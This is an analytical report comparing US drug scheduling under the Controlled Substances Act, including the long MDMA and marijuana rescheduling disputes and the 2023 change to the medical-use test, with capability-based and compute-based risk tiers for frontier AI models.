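# What drug scheduling disputes teach about capability-based AI risk tiers

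## How drug schedules and AI risk tiers work

The Controlled Substances Act (CSA) is the US law that sorts drugs with a risk of abuse into five classes, called schedules. Congress passed it in 1970 and repealed nearly all earlier federal drug-control law at the same time. Schedule I carries the strictest controls and Schedule V the lightest. A drug's schedule largely determines who may make it, whether a doctor may prescribe it and how a scientist may study it.

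AI risk tiers are newer and less settled than drug schedules. Some developers of advanced AI models, and some legislators, now sort models by what they can do or by how much computing power was used to train them. Each class has its own required safeguards or duties. The people who run either system must sort a range of dangers into classes before the evidence is complete, then decide what would move a drug or model to another class and who may object. Drug regulators have done this for more than fifty years, and the disputes are well documented. Little published work compares the two systems directly, so this report infers the parallels from how each one operates, except where a named author draws them.

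### The five schedules

The CSA gives the power to schedule drugs to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advises, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does HHS's analysis. Most medicines are not scheduled. *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal overview by the Congressional Research Service for members of Congress, cites a DEA estimate that controlled substances make up 10 to 11% of US prescriptions. Congress exempted alcohol and tobacco from the CSA by name.

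DEA must make three findings to place a drug in a schedule. According to DEA's *Drugs of Abuse* (2022), they cover the drug's accepted medical use, its potential for abuse, and its safety or risk of dependence. The table lists the findings for each schedule from the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), with examples from DEA's *Drug Scheduling*.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Currently accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence | Examples |
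|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety even under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD, ecstasy, peyote |
| II | High | Yes, in some cases with severe restrictions | Abuse may cause severe dependence | Cocaine, methamphetamine, fentanyl, oxycodone |
| III | Less than in I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, anabolic steroids, Tylenol with codeine |
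| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Xanax, Valium, tramadol |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Lyrica, cough preparations with a little codeine |

DEA also lists marijuana as an example of a Schedule I drug, but that is now only partly correct. In April 2026, the Department of Justice moved FDA-approved marijuana products and state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III (Congressional Research Service, *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*, 2026).

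Schedules I and II both require a high potential for abuse, so heroin and fentanyl are in different schedules mainly because fentanyl has an accepted medical use. Below Schedule II, the statute ranks drugs by comparison. A Schedule IV drug, for example, has a low potential for abuse relative to the drugs in Schedule III. The statute neither defines "potential for abuse" nor provides an independent unit for measuring it. Read literally, the findings for the five schedules also leave no place for a drug with a low potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, because Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse and every other schedule requires an accepted medical use.

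Congress wrote the first lists, and some drugs have since moved to a stricter or looser schedule, which is called rescheduling. For example, amphetamine and methylphenidate (Ritalin) began in Schedule III, and DEA now gives Ritalin and the amphetamine medicine Adderall as examples of Schedule II drugs.

### The eight factors

The findings are conclusions. Before reaching them, DEA must consider eight factors:

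1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse;
2. the scientific evidence on its pharmacological effect;
3. the current state of scientific knowledge about it;
4. the history and present pattern of its abuse;
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is;
6. the risk to public health;
7. its capacity to cause psychological or physical dependence;
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control, meaning a chemical one step away from it in manufacture.

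HHS covers factors 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 in full, and the scientific and medical side of the other three. The law sets no weights for the factors and no formula for combining them, so two careful officials could reach different conclusions from the same list. The list also omits medical benefit, which is considered in the separate finding on accepted medical use, so an official could fully understand a drug's dangers and still not know whether it belongs in Schedule I or II.

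### From petition to court

Congress can reschedule a drug by passing a law, without any scientific findings. The government can also skip those findings when a treaty obliges the United States to control a drug. All other scheduling decisions go through the agencies.

DEA can start proceedings on its own motion, at HHS's request, or in response to a petition from any interested party. DEA's procedural rules, published under *Hearings* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), require a petition to include the proposed rule's wording and the grounds for it, with a summary of any relevant medical or scientific evidence the petitioner knows of. DEA can refuse to accept a petition that lacks these parts, and it can deny an accepted one if the grounds seem too weak to justify opening proceedings. A petitioner can challenge the denial in court but will win only by showing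 that DEA acted arbitrarily.

DEA then gathers data and asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommended schedule. The U.S. Code requires this step when DEA wants to add a drug to the schedules or remove one, and DEA's rules in the eCFR extend it to transfers between schedules. HHS's recommendations bind DEA on scientific and medical matters, and if HHS recommends against controlling a drug, DEA may not control it. DEA maintains that it otherwise has final authority to schedule, reschedule or deschedule, so much of its discretion depends on which questions count as medical.

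If DEA concludes that there is substantial evidence for a change, it publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Interested persons have 30 days to request a hearing, and DEA may also take written comments. An administrative law judge presides over the hearing, according to the rules reproduced on CustomsMobile, to take factual evidence and expert opinion. Lawyers are supposed to keep their arguments for opening and closing statements or written briefs. The judge then writes a report with recommended findings and a recommended decision and serves it on the parties, according to the regulation on FindLaw. The head of DEA issues the final rule, along with the findings of fact and conclusions of law behind it. If all interested persons waive the hearing, DEA can issue the final rule without one.

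Anyone harmed by the final decision has 30 days to petition a federal appeals court. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review* (2023), the court must accept DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. On questions of law, the Congressional Research Service points to *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges may now be more willing to reject DEA's interpretation of the CSA.

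This process is slow. HHS only has to answer within "a reasonable time", and plaintiffs in a 2019 case documented an average delay of about nine years in deciding petitions to reclassify drugs. Congress has created two faster procedures. One is temporary scheduling, an emergency placement in Schedule I. The other, created in 2015, is for newly approved drugs. When HHS recommends one for Schedules II to V, DEA must issue an interim rule within 90 days, and the comments and any hearing come afterwards.

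### What a schedule changes in practice

Nearly all the CSA's obligations and penalties depend on a drug's schedule, including the limits on prescriptions. A doctor cannot prescribe a Schedule I drug at all. A Schedule II prescription allows no refills, and a Schedule III or IV prescription allows at most five, within six months of its date, according to the statute's text on OpenJurist. For Schedule V drugs, the CSA requires only that they be dispensed for a medical purpose, although other laws usually require a prescription.

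Researchers face much tighter restrictions on Schedule I drugs than on drugs in other schedules. People may lawfully produce, dispense or possess Schedule I drugs only for federally approved scientific studies. Evidence of a medical use could move a drug out of Schedule I, but much of that evidence has to come from research done under these restrictions.

Controlled drugs are supplied through a closed system. Every manufacturer, distributor, pharmacy and practitioner who handles them must register with the DEA and keep records, so that someone is accountable for each drug until it reaches a patient. For drugs in Schedules I and II, buyers must also place written orders, manufacturers and distributors must keep their stock in a safe or vault, and the DEA sets yearly production quotas for the country and for each manufacturer.

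Penalties depend on the particular drug and the amount as well as the schedule. Distributing a large quantity of heroin or LSD (Schedule I) carries ten years to life in prison, the same as distributing a large quantity of cocaine or methamphetamine (Schedule II). Simple possession of a controlled drug without authorisation can bring up to a year in prison and a minimum fine of $1,000.

### The parts of an AI risk tier

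Risk tiers mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. A tier consists of a threat, a capability threshold, a test and a set of safeguards.

An AI developer might worry that someone without specialist training could use a model to make a biological weapon. The developer therefore defines a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The threshold might be that the model gives substantial help to a person with only basic training in biology. Nobody can test this by having a novice try to build a weapon, so the developer's staff rely on indirect tests. They might give the model exam-style questions about laboratory work, ask experts to probe it over long sessions, or compare how novices perform with and without its help. If the results show that the model has reached the threshold, or if staff can't rule it out, the safeguards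 apply. These could include tighter security against theft of the model, filters that block dangerous requests, and limits on who gets access. All the models with the same set of safeguards make up a risk tier.

The scheme loosely resembles ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides that process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A capability threshold belongs to planning, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk. Testing belongs to analysis, and the safeguards belong to mitigation. However, the safety standards the paper draws on define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and a capability threshold measures neither directly. It concerns what a model could do for someone who tried to misuse it, not how many people will try or how many of them will get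 past the safeguards.

Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's capabilities depend on context, prompting and the tools it can use. A model that fails a test may pass it later if it is given better instructions or a search engine. A drug's schedule can also depend on how it is prepared. Under the CSA, a codeine preparation can fall in Schedule III at up to 1.8 grams per 100 millilitres, and in Schedule V at up to 200 milligrams per 100 millilitres, provided that the other ingredients qualify. Still, drug regulators have a fixed product to examine, which AI evaluators often lack.

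### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A compute threshold works from a different quantity. It is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, and the unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. For a standard model, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

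Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it against records without testing the model. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Two models with the same training compute can differ a great deal in what they can do, and as training methods improve, a given level of ability needs less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate guide to danger over time. Capability thresholds are more directly related to the danger, but nobody can apply one with confidence until there is a model to test, and the result is only as reliable as the test.

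*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary. Besides compute, it mentions the number of users, which measures a model's reach. It recommends that policymakers prepare to update a threshold's value and, if necessary, replace the metric. Replacing the metric seems harder, because companies will have organised their compliance around the old one.

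So far, capability thresholds appear mainly in company policies, and compute thresholds mainly in law. The company policies, called frontier safety frameworks, are published documents that set capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. The company writes the framework, usually runs the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can amend the document. When a threshold is in law, a legislature or regulator sets it, and a developer who ignores it can face penalties. The EU and California have both set compute thresholds this way. Company policy and law can overlap, since a law can require a developer to publish a framework and follow it.

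### Which part answers to which

| Question | Drug scheduling | AI risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| What do people classify? | A drug, sometimes at a stated strength | A model |
| What harm do they fear? | Abuse, dependence and damage to public health | A named threat, such as help with a biological weapon |
| What marks the line? | The finding on potential for abuse | The capability threshold |
| What can serve as a proxy? | Chemical structure | Training compute |
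| What evidence do they use? | The eight-factor analysis | Tests of the model |
| Who assesses it? | FDA, on behalf of HHS | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who decides? | DEA, or Congress | The developer under its own policy, or a regulator under law |
| What follows? | Registration, quotas, prescription limits, criminal penalties | Security, filters, access limits, legal duties |
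| Where does benefit count? | In the classification, as accepted medical use | Mostly later, in the decision whether and how to release the model |
| How can an outsider object? | Petition, hearing, appeal to a court | No general right under a company policy; under law, it depends on the statute |

Schedules and tiers work in much the same way, since each attaches a set of controls to a class. The match between potential for abuse and a capability threshold is weaker. Once a drug has reached the street, DEA can look at how people abuse it, whereas a developer usually has to judge a model before anyone outside the company has used it. The rows on who assesses and who decides hardly match where a company runs its own framework, because one organisation then does the work that the CSA splits between HHS and DEA.

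The most fundamental difference is in how the two systems treat benefit. Under the CSA, benefit is part of the classification. Cocaine is in Schedule II because it has an accepted medical use, and without that use the same potential for abuse would put it in Schedule I. The test is crude, closer to a yes or no than to a measure of how much good a drug does. Still, evidence of benefit can move a drug between schedules, so the schedule number is not a clean ranking of danger, and peyote, for example, is in a stricter schedule than fentanyl.

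Most AI thresholds are based on danger alone. A model that could help someone build a weapon crosses the line whether or not it also speeds up cancer research. The developer considers benefits afterwards, when deciding whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues likewise place decisions about risk acceptance and deployment after risk analysis. This keeps the measurement of danger separate from arguments about usefulness, which seems an advantage over the CSA. However, a researcher whose legitimate work is blocked by the safeguards can't get the model moved to a lower tier by proving that the work is valuable. The researcher has to ask whoever controls access to the model for an exception.

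## MDMA and marijuana, 1972 to 2016: petitions and the meaning of "accepted medical use"

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I when it passed the CSA in 1970. A reform group asked the government to move it two years later, and similar requests followed over the next four decades from a coalition of advocates and patients, two state governors and two private individuals. DEA refused them all. Most of the argument concerned the phrase "currently accepted medical use", which Congress had left undefined. DEA developed its definition partly in a dispute over MDMA (ecstasy), and the rulings on each drug influenced the other case.

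### Why medical use decided the marijuana petitions

The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) filed the 1972 petition. The dispute over it lasted 22 years and went five times to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1977, the court narrowed the choice to Schedules I and II. It found that only those schedules would satisfy the rules on trade permits, quotas and records in the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that covers cannabis and includes the United States as a member. Both schedules require a high potential for abuse, so the choice between them depended on medical use.

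A petitioner therefore gained little by showing that marijuana was less harmful than heroin. In its *Denial of Petition To Initiate Proceedings To Reschedule Marijuana* (2016), DEA called medical use "the only determinative issue" and said it did not need to assess marijuana's relative potential for abuse. It published an assessment anyway because of public interest in the subject.

DEA takes the same position where no treaty applies. Mikos (2024), in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling*, traces this to the 1970s. If DEA finds that a drug has no accepted medical use, it puts the drug in Schedule I, however low the potential for abuse. This rule fills a gap in the statute, which doesn't say where to place drugs that are fairly safe but have no accepted medical use. Mikos, a law professor, thinks the rule contradicts the statute's criteria for Schedule I. But DEA has kept it, so the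 outcome of a petition depends almost entirely on how the agency defines medical use.

### The therapists' case for MDMA

In the early 1980s some psychiatrists, marriage counsellors and other therapists quietly gave MDMA to clients during therapy. It was not a controlled drug, and no company had asked FDA to approve it. In January 1984 DEA staff drew up a recommendation to place it in Schedule I, which they sent to HHS in March.

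HHS's review was perfunctory. According to *Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1987), the First Circuit ruling that came out of the dispute, the FDA official in charge searched the agency's files and found nothing on MDMA. HHS then corrected typographical errors in DEA's eight-factor analysis and agreed with it. It consulted neither a medical organisation nor FDA's own panel of experts on drug abuse. There was also evidence that FDA analysts had failed to pass on a letter from the National Institute on Drug Abuse disputing DEA's animal evidence of abuse potential.

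DEA announced its plan in July 1984, and objections arrived within weeks. According to MAPS's *Introduction to the Legal Records of the DEA Administrative Law Judge Hearings*, they took DEA wholly by surprise because its staff had not known that therapists used the drug. This account comes from the objectors' side. MAPS promotes psychedelic research, and its president, Rick Doblin, helped to organise the objectors. Their requests differed at first. The index in MAPS's *Introduction to the Legal Record of the DEA's 1984-1988 MDMA Scheduling Hearings* (1988) lists a letter from a Dr. Shulgin proposing Schedule III and one from David Nichols, a professor of medicinal chemistry, who wanted DEA to wait for more research. At the hearing the objectors settled on Schedule III, which would have let doctors go on using MDMA and made it easier to study. The drug company Hoffmann-La Roche had no particular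 interest in MDMA but joined in because it wanted a broad definition of medical use.

While the hearing was still under way, DEA used its new temporary scheduling power to put MDMA in Schedule I from July 1985. Two federal appeals courts later threw out the temporary order on procedural grounds, according to *United States v. Franz* (M.D. Fla. 1993). According to MAPS, the flaw was that Congress had given the power to the Attorney General, who had never formally delegated it to DEA.

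The administrative law judge, Francis Young, heard 33 witnesses and received 95 exhibits. In May 1986 he concluded that MDMA met none of the three criteria for Schedule I and recommended Schedule III. The DEA Administrator rejected this recommendation and put the drug in Schedule I. He held that a drug has an accepted medical use only if FDA has approved it for sale across state lines. FDA had not approved MDMA, so the therapists' testimony was irrelevant under this test.

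### Grinspoon v. DEA

Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard Medical School psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA, challenged the rule in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. In 1987 the court struck down the Administrator's definition and sent the decision back to DEA.

The judges noted that FDA can refuse a drug for nonmedical reasons, such as missing patent information or a misleading label. A drug made and sold within a single state does not need FDA approval for interstate marketing. Grinspoon added that nobody had a commercial reason to seek approval for MDMA, because nobody could patent it. Congress had mentioned FDA approval in the CSA's emergency power, which requires no hearing, and the judges inferred that Congress had not meant approval to be a shortcut in ordinary cases. If approval settled the question, the hearing the statute requires would be "an empty formality" on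 two of the three criteria.

The court ruled that FDA approval is enough to prove an accepted medical use, but that a lack of approval does not prove there is none. It did not set a test for drugs without approval. Grinspoon wanted the medical community's opinion to decide, and he had some support, because officials of DEA's predecessor had told Congress in 1970 that the medical profession would make that judgement. The court gave their testimony little weight. Since Congress had not defined the phrase, the judges thought DEA should try again to define it.

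Grinspoon lost his argument about MDMA's potential for abuse. DEA had relied heavily on MDMA's resemblance to drugs already in Schedules I and II, especially MDA, a close chemical relative. Grinspoon replied that 17 of the 28 known drugs in the same chemical family were uncontrolled at the end of 1983, and that caffeine is a stimulant too. The judges admitted that they might have preferred his reading of the evidence if the decision had been theirs, but they deferred to DEA.

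DEA put MDMA back in Schedule I in February 1988, this time using a list of eight characteristics that a drug with an accepted medical use should have. MAPS reports that Grinspoon did not appeal again, largely because the same list was about to come up in the marijuana case.

### Judge Young's second recommendation

NORML's petition had by then reached a hearing, also before Judge Young. The Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics argued alongside NORML for Schedule II. Patients and doctors testified that marijuana eased the side effects of chemotherapy, helped with glaucoma and reduced muscle spasms in multiple sclerosis. Young recommended Schedule II in 1988. He found that a "respectable minority" of American doctors accepted these uses and thought that was enough.

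The Administrator rejected the recommendation in December 1989 and called Young's standard "preposterous". He wanted clinical trials and a full account of the drug's chemistry and toxicology, and he argued that most doctors form their opinions from such data anyway.

Each side had a reasonable point. Whether a treatment is "accepted" depends on people's judgment, and a doctor can accept one before anyone has run a large trial. But the testimony for marijuana was weak by scientific standards. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1994), the next Administrator noted that all but one of the doctors had been unable to identify under oath the studies they claimed to rely on. They relied on their patients' stories and their own impressions.

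DEA won most of the argument when the case first reached the appeals court. In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1991), the D.C. Circuit found the statutory phrase ambiguous and deferred to the agency, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. It held that how to weigh scientific uncertainty against anecdotal evidence was a policy judgement for DEA. It also read the *Grinspoon* ruling narrowly, so that DEA could not demand FDA approval as such but could apply FDA's scientific standards. This took away much of what Grinspoon had won, because those standards are the hardest part of getting approval.

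The judges objected to three of the eight characteristics: that the drug be generally available, that standard medical references recognise its clinical use, and that a substantial segment of doctors use it. One purpose of Schedule I is to make drugs hard for doctors to obtain, so a drug on it could hardly be in general use. The court called these conditions "logically impossible to satisfy" and asked DEA to explain what part they had played.

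### The five-part test

A new Administrator answered in March 1992. He maintained that his predecessor had not relied on two of the three conditions, and that the one about reference works had really been a point about marijuana's chemistry. He then replaced the eight characteristics with a five-part test. A drug has a currently accepted medical use only if it passes every part:

1. The drug has a known and reproducible chemistry.
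2. There are adequate studies of its safety.
3. Adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works.
4. Qualified experts accept it.
5. The scientific evidence is widely available.

Under this test he again denied the petition, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial in 1994. The judges found that a Schedule I drug could meet every requirement on the list, and the petitioners conceded this. The petitioners complained that DEA had published the earlier list of eight 17 days after the evidence closed, too late for them to prepare for it. The court replied that they had nearly two years afterward to ask DEA to reopen the record and never did. It also rejected a claim of bias, although it had already sent the case back to the agency four times.

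DEA continued to treat FDA approval as a separate way to establish accepted medical use, so only drugs without that approval had to pass the five-part test. The Department of Justice's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024) attributes DEA's repeated refusals to marijuana's failure to meet either standard.

### What counts as a study

Jon Gettman, a private individual, filed the next petition in 1995, and DEA denied it in 2001. He appealed along with *High Times*, the marijuana magazine. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal without considering the merits, because neither could show the personal injury required for standing to sue in federal court.

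The Coalition to Reschedule Cannabis petitioned in October 2002 to move marijuana to Schedule III, IV or V. HHS completed its review in December 2006, and DEA denied the petition four and a half years later. The petitioners challenged the denial in court. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *Americans for Safe Access v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2013), although their record looked strong, with more than two hundred peer-reviewed studies by their count. The ruling is the clearest account of how much evidence the test requires.

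The judges had to decide whether DEA had acted arbitrarily, and they noted at the start that they were not deciding whether marijuana has medical benefits. Because a drug must pass all five parts of the test, they looked only at the third, which requires "adequate and well-controlled studies". The petitioners took this to mean published, peer-reviewed studies that suggested marijuana worked. DEA took it to mean studies of the quality that FDA expects in an application to sell a new drug.

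Drug trials usually go through three phases. Phase I gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 80 people, mainly to test its safety and how the body handles it. Phase II explores whether it works, usually in no more than several hundred patients, and Phase III tries to confirm the result in several hundred to several thousand. DEA found that researchers had completed some Phase I work on marijuana but no Phase II or III trials. The court observed that peer review gives only a minimal assurance of quality. It found DEA's reading "eminently reasonable" and deferred to it.

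They treated the petitioners' best source the same way. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a respected advisory body, had suggested that cannabinoids (the compounds characteristic of cannabis) might help patients who have severe pain, nausea and loss of appetite all at once. DEA read the report as a call for more research, and the court found that reading fair.

The ruling is hard to fault scientifically, since two hundred small or uncontrolled studies may prove less than two good trials. But Congress may not have wanted to require trials of that kind. "Accepted" could have a looser meaning, and officials had described it to Congress in looser terms in 1970. The court did not have to settle what Congress meant, because the petitioners did not seriously dispute the five-part test, only how DEA had applied it.

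### Marijuana under the test in 2016

Two more petitions were already pending. Bryan Krumm had filed one in 2009, and Lincoln Chafee and Christine Gregoire, the governors of Rhode Island and Washington, had filed the other in November 2011, asking for Schedule II. DEA took 19 months to refer the governors' petition to HHS, HHS took two years to answer, and DEA took another 13 months to decide. DEA denied both petitions in letters dated 19 July 2016, finding that marijuana failed every part of the test.

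**Chemistry.** FDA assessed all strains of the plant together because the petitions defined marijuana that way, though strains can differ greatly in what they contain. It found that nobody could make a standardised dose from such a drug. In its 2006 review of the earlier petition, HHS had counted about 483 components, 66 of them cannabinoids, and noted that no one had analysed them all. Kreit (2026) argues in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* that the chemistry requirement alone was enough to defeat the petitions, since the plant will always vary. A petition for one standardised strain might have done better, though success would have left all other marijuana in Schedule I.

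**Safety.** DEA found no adequate safety studies. It added that no well-controlled trial had shown specific benefits that outweighed the known risks.

There were no adequate and well-controlled studies of efficacy here either. HHS acknowledged that research had progressed since 2006, but its reviewers found methodological problems in the published studies. They wanted researchers to deliver consistent, reproducible doses, possibly by a method other than smoking.

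**Expert acceptance.** DEA concluded that qualified experts did not accept marijuana for medical use. HHS had explained in 2006 that a serious conflict of opinion among experts was enough to fail this part. The government did not count state medical marijuana laws toward acceptance because it did not regard them as scientific evidence.

**Availability of evidence.** DEA found that the scientific evidence was not widely available. The complaint in 2006 had been that researchers seldom provided raw data in a form others could check.

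The last four parts tend to be met or failed together. Without large trials there is no proof of efficacy, little evidence on safety, less for experts to agree about and little data to circulate. So for marijuana, the five parts came down to two problems, a variable plant and a lack of trials.

DEA could also present the result as out of its hands, even though it had written the test for accepted medical use that HHS applied in its 2006 review. FDA Law Blog's *Still Not Ready for Prime Time* (2016) explained that HHS's medical findings bind DEA, which had to deny any petition once HHS found no such use.

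### Does Schedule I block the research needed to leave it?

Petitioners have long complained that the system is circular because a drug needs trials to leave Schedule I, and Schedule I makes trials harder to run. One version of this complaint succeeded on logical grounds when the 1991 court agreed that DEA could not require widespread medical use of a drug while forbidding that use. DEA dropped those conditions.

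The practical version is harder to judge. Grinspoon had listed the obstacles in 1987. Besides getting the study approved, a researcher must obtain a special registration from DEA and meet extra security and reporting rules. Researchers also face bureaucratic delays, wary volunteers, and university review boards that hesitate to approve the work. The First Circuit accepted that Schedule I would impede his research but held that this made no legal difference, because nothing in the CSA requires DEA to consider the effect on research.

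Mikos says the trials DEA wants are nearly impossible to set up for a drug under Schedule I restrictions. The Drug Policy Alliance and MAPS, two reform groups, go further in a joint report, accusing DEA and NIDA of deliberately impeding research while citing the lack of research as grounds for refusal. They call this a "Catch-22". In one of their examples, an administrative law judge sided with a researcher who wanted a supply of marijuana independent of the government's, but DEA overruled the judge. In 2016 researchers' only legal source was still the University of Mississippi, which grew marijuana under a contract with NIDA.

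DEA has always replied that researchers are free to do the studies. In 1986 the Administrator wrote that people who wanted to study MDMA had "available avenues". When the marijuana petitioners raised the problem at oral argument in 2012, the D.C. Circuit declined to consider it because they had not raised it with DEA first and had no evidence in the record. The judges added that the trials seemed to be missing because nobody had completed them, and they cited HHS's stated policy of supporting such research. That remark carries little weight, since a policy of supporting research does not show how easy the research is to do.

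In a letter about the governors' petition, Rosenberg (2016), then DEA's acting head, reported that NIDA was filling requests for research marijuana in 25 days on average. He also reported that 90 researchers were registered to study cannabidiol (CBD), one constituent of marijuana, in human subjects. DEA had waived some of its rules for CBD trials and had approved every waiver application. It would also approve more growers, under a policy it published with the denials.

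These figures rebut the charge that DEA allows no research, but they are much weaker evidence against the charge that Schedule I discourages it. The 25-day average covers only the supply of the drug, not the time a researcher spends getting a study approved and registered, and it leaves out people who gave up or never applied. The CBD figure concerns one compound, for which DEA had relaxed its rules. According to Rosenberg, DEA did this to let researchers change the scope of their studies more easily, which suggests that the ordinary rules had made that difficult. The offer to license more growers also implies that one had not been enough. Even HHS, which recommended against the petitions in 2015, mentioned concerns in that recommendation about whether the federal system was flexible enough for the growing interest in research.

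Lack of money may also explain the missing trials. Kreit calls the kind of trials FDA requires incredibly expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for them if competitors can sell the same plant. Grinspoon made a similar argument about MDMA. If so, moving marijuana to Schedule II would have reduced researchers' paperwork but left them without a sponsor, and marijuana might still have failed the test. Most plausibly, Schedule I made the research slower and more expensive, and DEA's test required the kind of evidence that was already the most expensive to produce. Neither side offered figures that would separate the effect of scheduling from the effect of trial costs.

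### The right to petition and the power to win

The right to petition is broad. The D.C. Circuit noted in 2013 that petitioners do not have to prove to the agency that they were personally injured. DEA eventually answered each petition.

| Petitioner | Filed | DEA's last denial | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORML, later with allied groups | 1972 | 1992, after earlier refusals | 20 years |
| Jon Gettman | 1995 | 2001 | About 6 years |
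| Coalition to Reschedule Cannabis | 2002 | 2011 | Nearly 9 years |
| Bryan Krumm | 2009 | 2016 | About 7 years |
| Governors of Rhode Island and Washington | 2011 | 2016 | Under 5 years |

High office may have bought the governors a quicker answer, but they got the same one as Krumm, on the same day.

Getting a court to hear an appeal is harder than filing a petition. The 2013 appeal depended on whether Michael Krawitz, a disabled Air Force veteran, could show an injury. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave him free medical care, but because marijuana was in Schedule I, its doctors would not fill in the forms he needed for Oregon's medical marijuana programme. He paid an outside doctor about $140 a year to do it. Two of the three judges accepted that expense as an injury, and the third would have dismissed the case.

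Petitioners could win in court without changing a drug's schedule, because judges would correct DEA's reasoning but would not choose a schedule for it. Judges sent the marijuana petition back to DEA four times and the MDMA rule once. Each time, the agency reconsidered, gave new reasons and left the drug in Schedule I.

Petitioners did best before Judge Young, who heard witnesses on both drugs and recommended a less strict schedule for each, but DEA did not have to follow his recommendations. DEA denied the later petitions without opening proceedings, so those petitioners never had a hearing at which to call witnesses. The statute did give the MDMA therapists the chance of a hearing, because they were objecting to a rule that DEA itself had proposed.

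The petitions forced DEA to publish a definition of medical use and to remove the conditions that no Schedule I drug could meet. Doblin had never expected to win, but he was glad to have delayed the ban on MDMA and put the therapists' evidence on the public record.

DEA soon came to rely on the published definition to reject petitions to reschedule marijuana. Another individual, Stephen Zyskiewicz, filed one in January 2020. According to a later court filing, *Sisley v. DEA CA9 Petition for Review* (2021), the agency denied it that year, reusing its reasons from 2016. Marijuana's prospects improved only in 2023, when HHS completed a review requested by President Biden and replaced DEA's test with an easier one.

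## Marijuana, 2022 to 2026: a new test for medical use

In October 2022 President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's schedule. HHS replied on 29 August 2023 with a letter recommending that DEA move the drug to Schedule III. Eight years earlier HHS had recommended against any change. Marijuana passed in 2023 because HHS used a new test for medical use in place of DEA's five-part test, which the drug would still have failed.

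### The two-part test

Under the new test, HHS first checks whether licensed health professionals have widespread current experience treating patients with the drug in programmes that a state or other US jurisdiction has authorised. If they do, FDA checks whether there is some credible scientific support for at least one of those uses. A drug that passes both parts has a currently accepted medical use, whether or not FDA has approved it.

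For the first part of the test, HHS found that 30,000 practitioners were authorized to recommend marijuana to more than six million patients (Houck 2026, *FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Those Subject to State-Issued Licenses Rescheduled*). For the second, FDA reviewed research on seven conditions and found credible support for three: pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea and vomiting from chemotherapy. The evidence on the other four, which included anxiety and epilepsy, was too weak or too mixed. HHS added that these findings fell short of the proof of safety and effectiveness that FDA would need to approve marijuana as a medicine.

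Most of the grounds for rejecting the earlier petitions no longer applied. The new test has no chemistry requirement, so the plant's variable chemistry did not disqualify it. Smaller and less rigorous studies could count as credible support, so the lack of Phase III trials did not disqualify it either. In 2016 the government had refused to treat state medical marijuana laws as evidence of acceptance, but the first part of the new test depends on the programmes those laws created.

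The first part also brings back the requirement of widespread medical use, which the D.C. Circuit had objected to in 1991. Marijuana can meet it only because most states set up programmes that federal law did not allow. A Schedule I drug without such programmes cannot pass this part, however good the research on it, and would have to qualify by one of the older routes.

The count of six million patients is also weaker evidence of medical value than it seems. Doctors and patients can be wrong about whether a treatment works, and some people may have registered mainly to buy marijuana legally. The second part of the test is meant to screen out popular treatments that do nothing, but it requires only "some" credible support, which gives officials a lot of discretion.

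### Marijuana's harms beside those of other drugs

An accepted medical use takes a drug out of Schedule I but does not determine which schedule it moves to. To place marijuana in Schedule III, HHS also had to find that it had less potential for abuse than the drugs in Schedules I and II, and that dependence on it matched the Schedule III description.

HHS compared marijuana with heroin from Schedule I; fentanyl, cocaine, oxycodone and hydrocodone from Schedule II; ketamine from Schedule III; and benzodiazepines (such as Xanax and Valium), the sleeping pill zolpidem and tramadol from Schedule IV. It ranked the drugs on measures such as calls to poison centres, emergency visits, hospital admissions, diagnoses of serious substance use disorder and overdose deaths. For some measures, it adjusted for how many people use each drug. Marijuana was the most widely used illicit drug in the comparison,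 so raw totals could overstate its harm per user.

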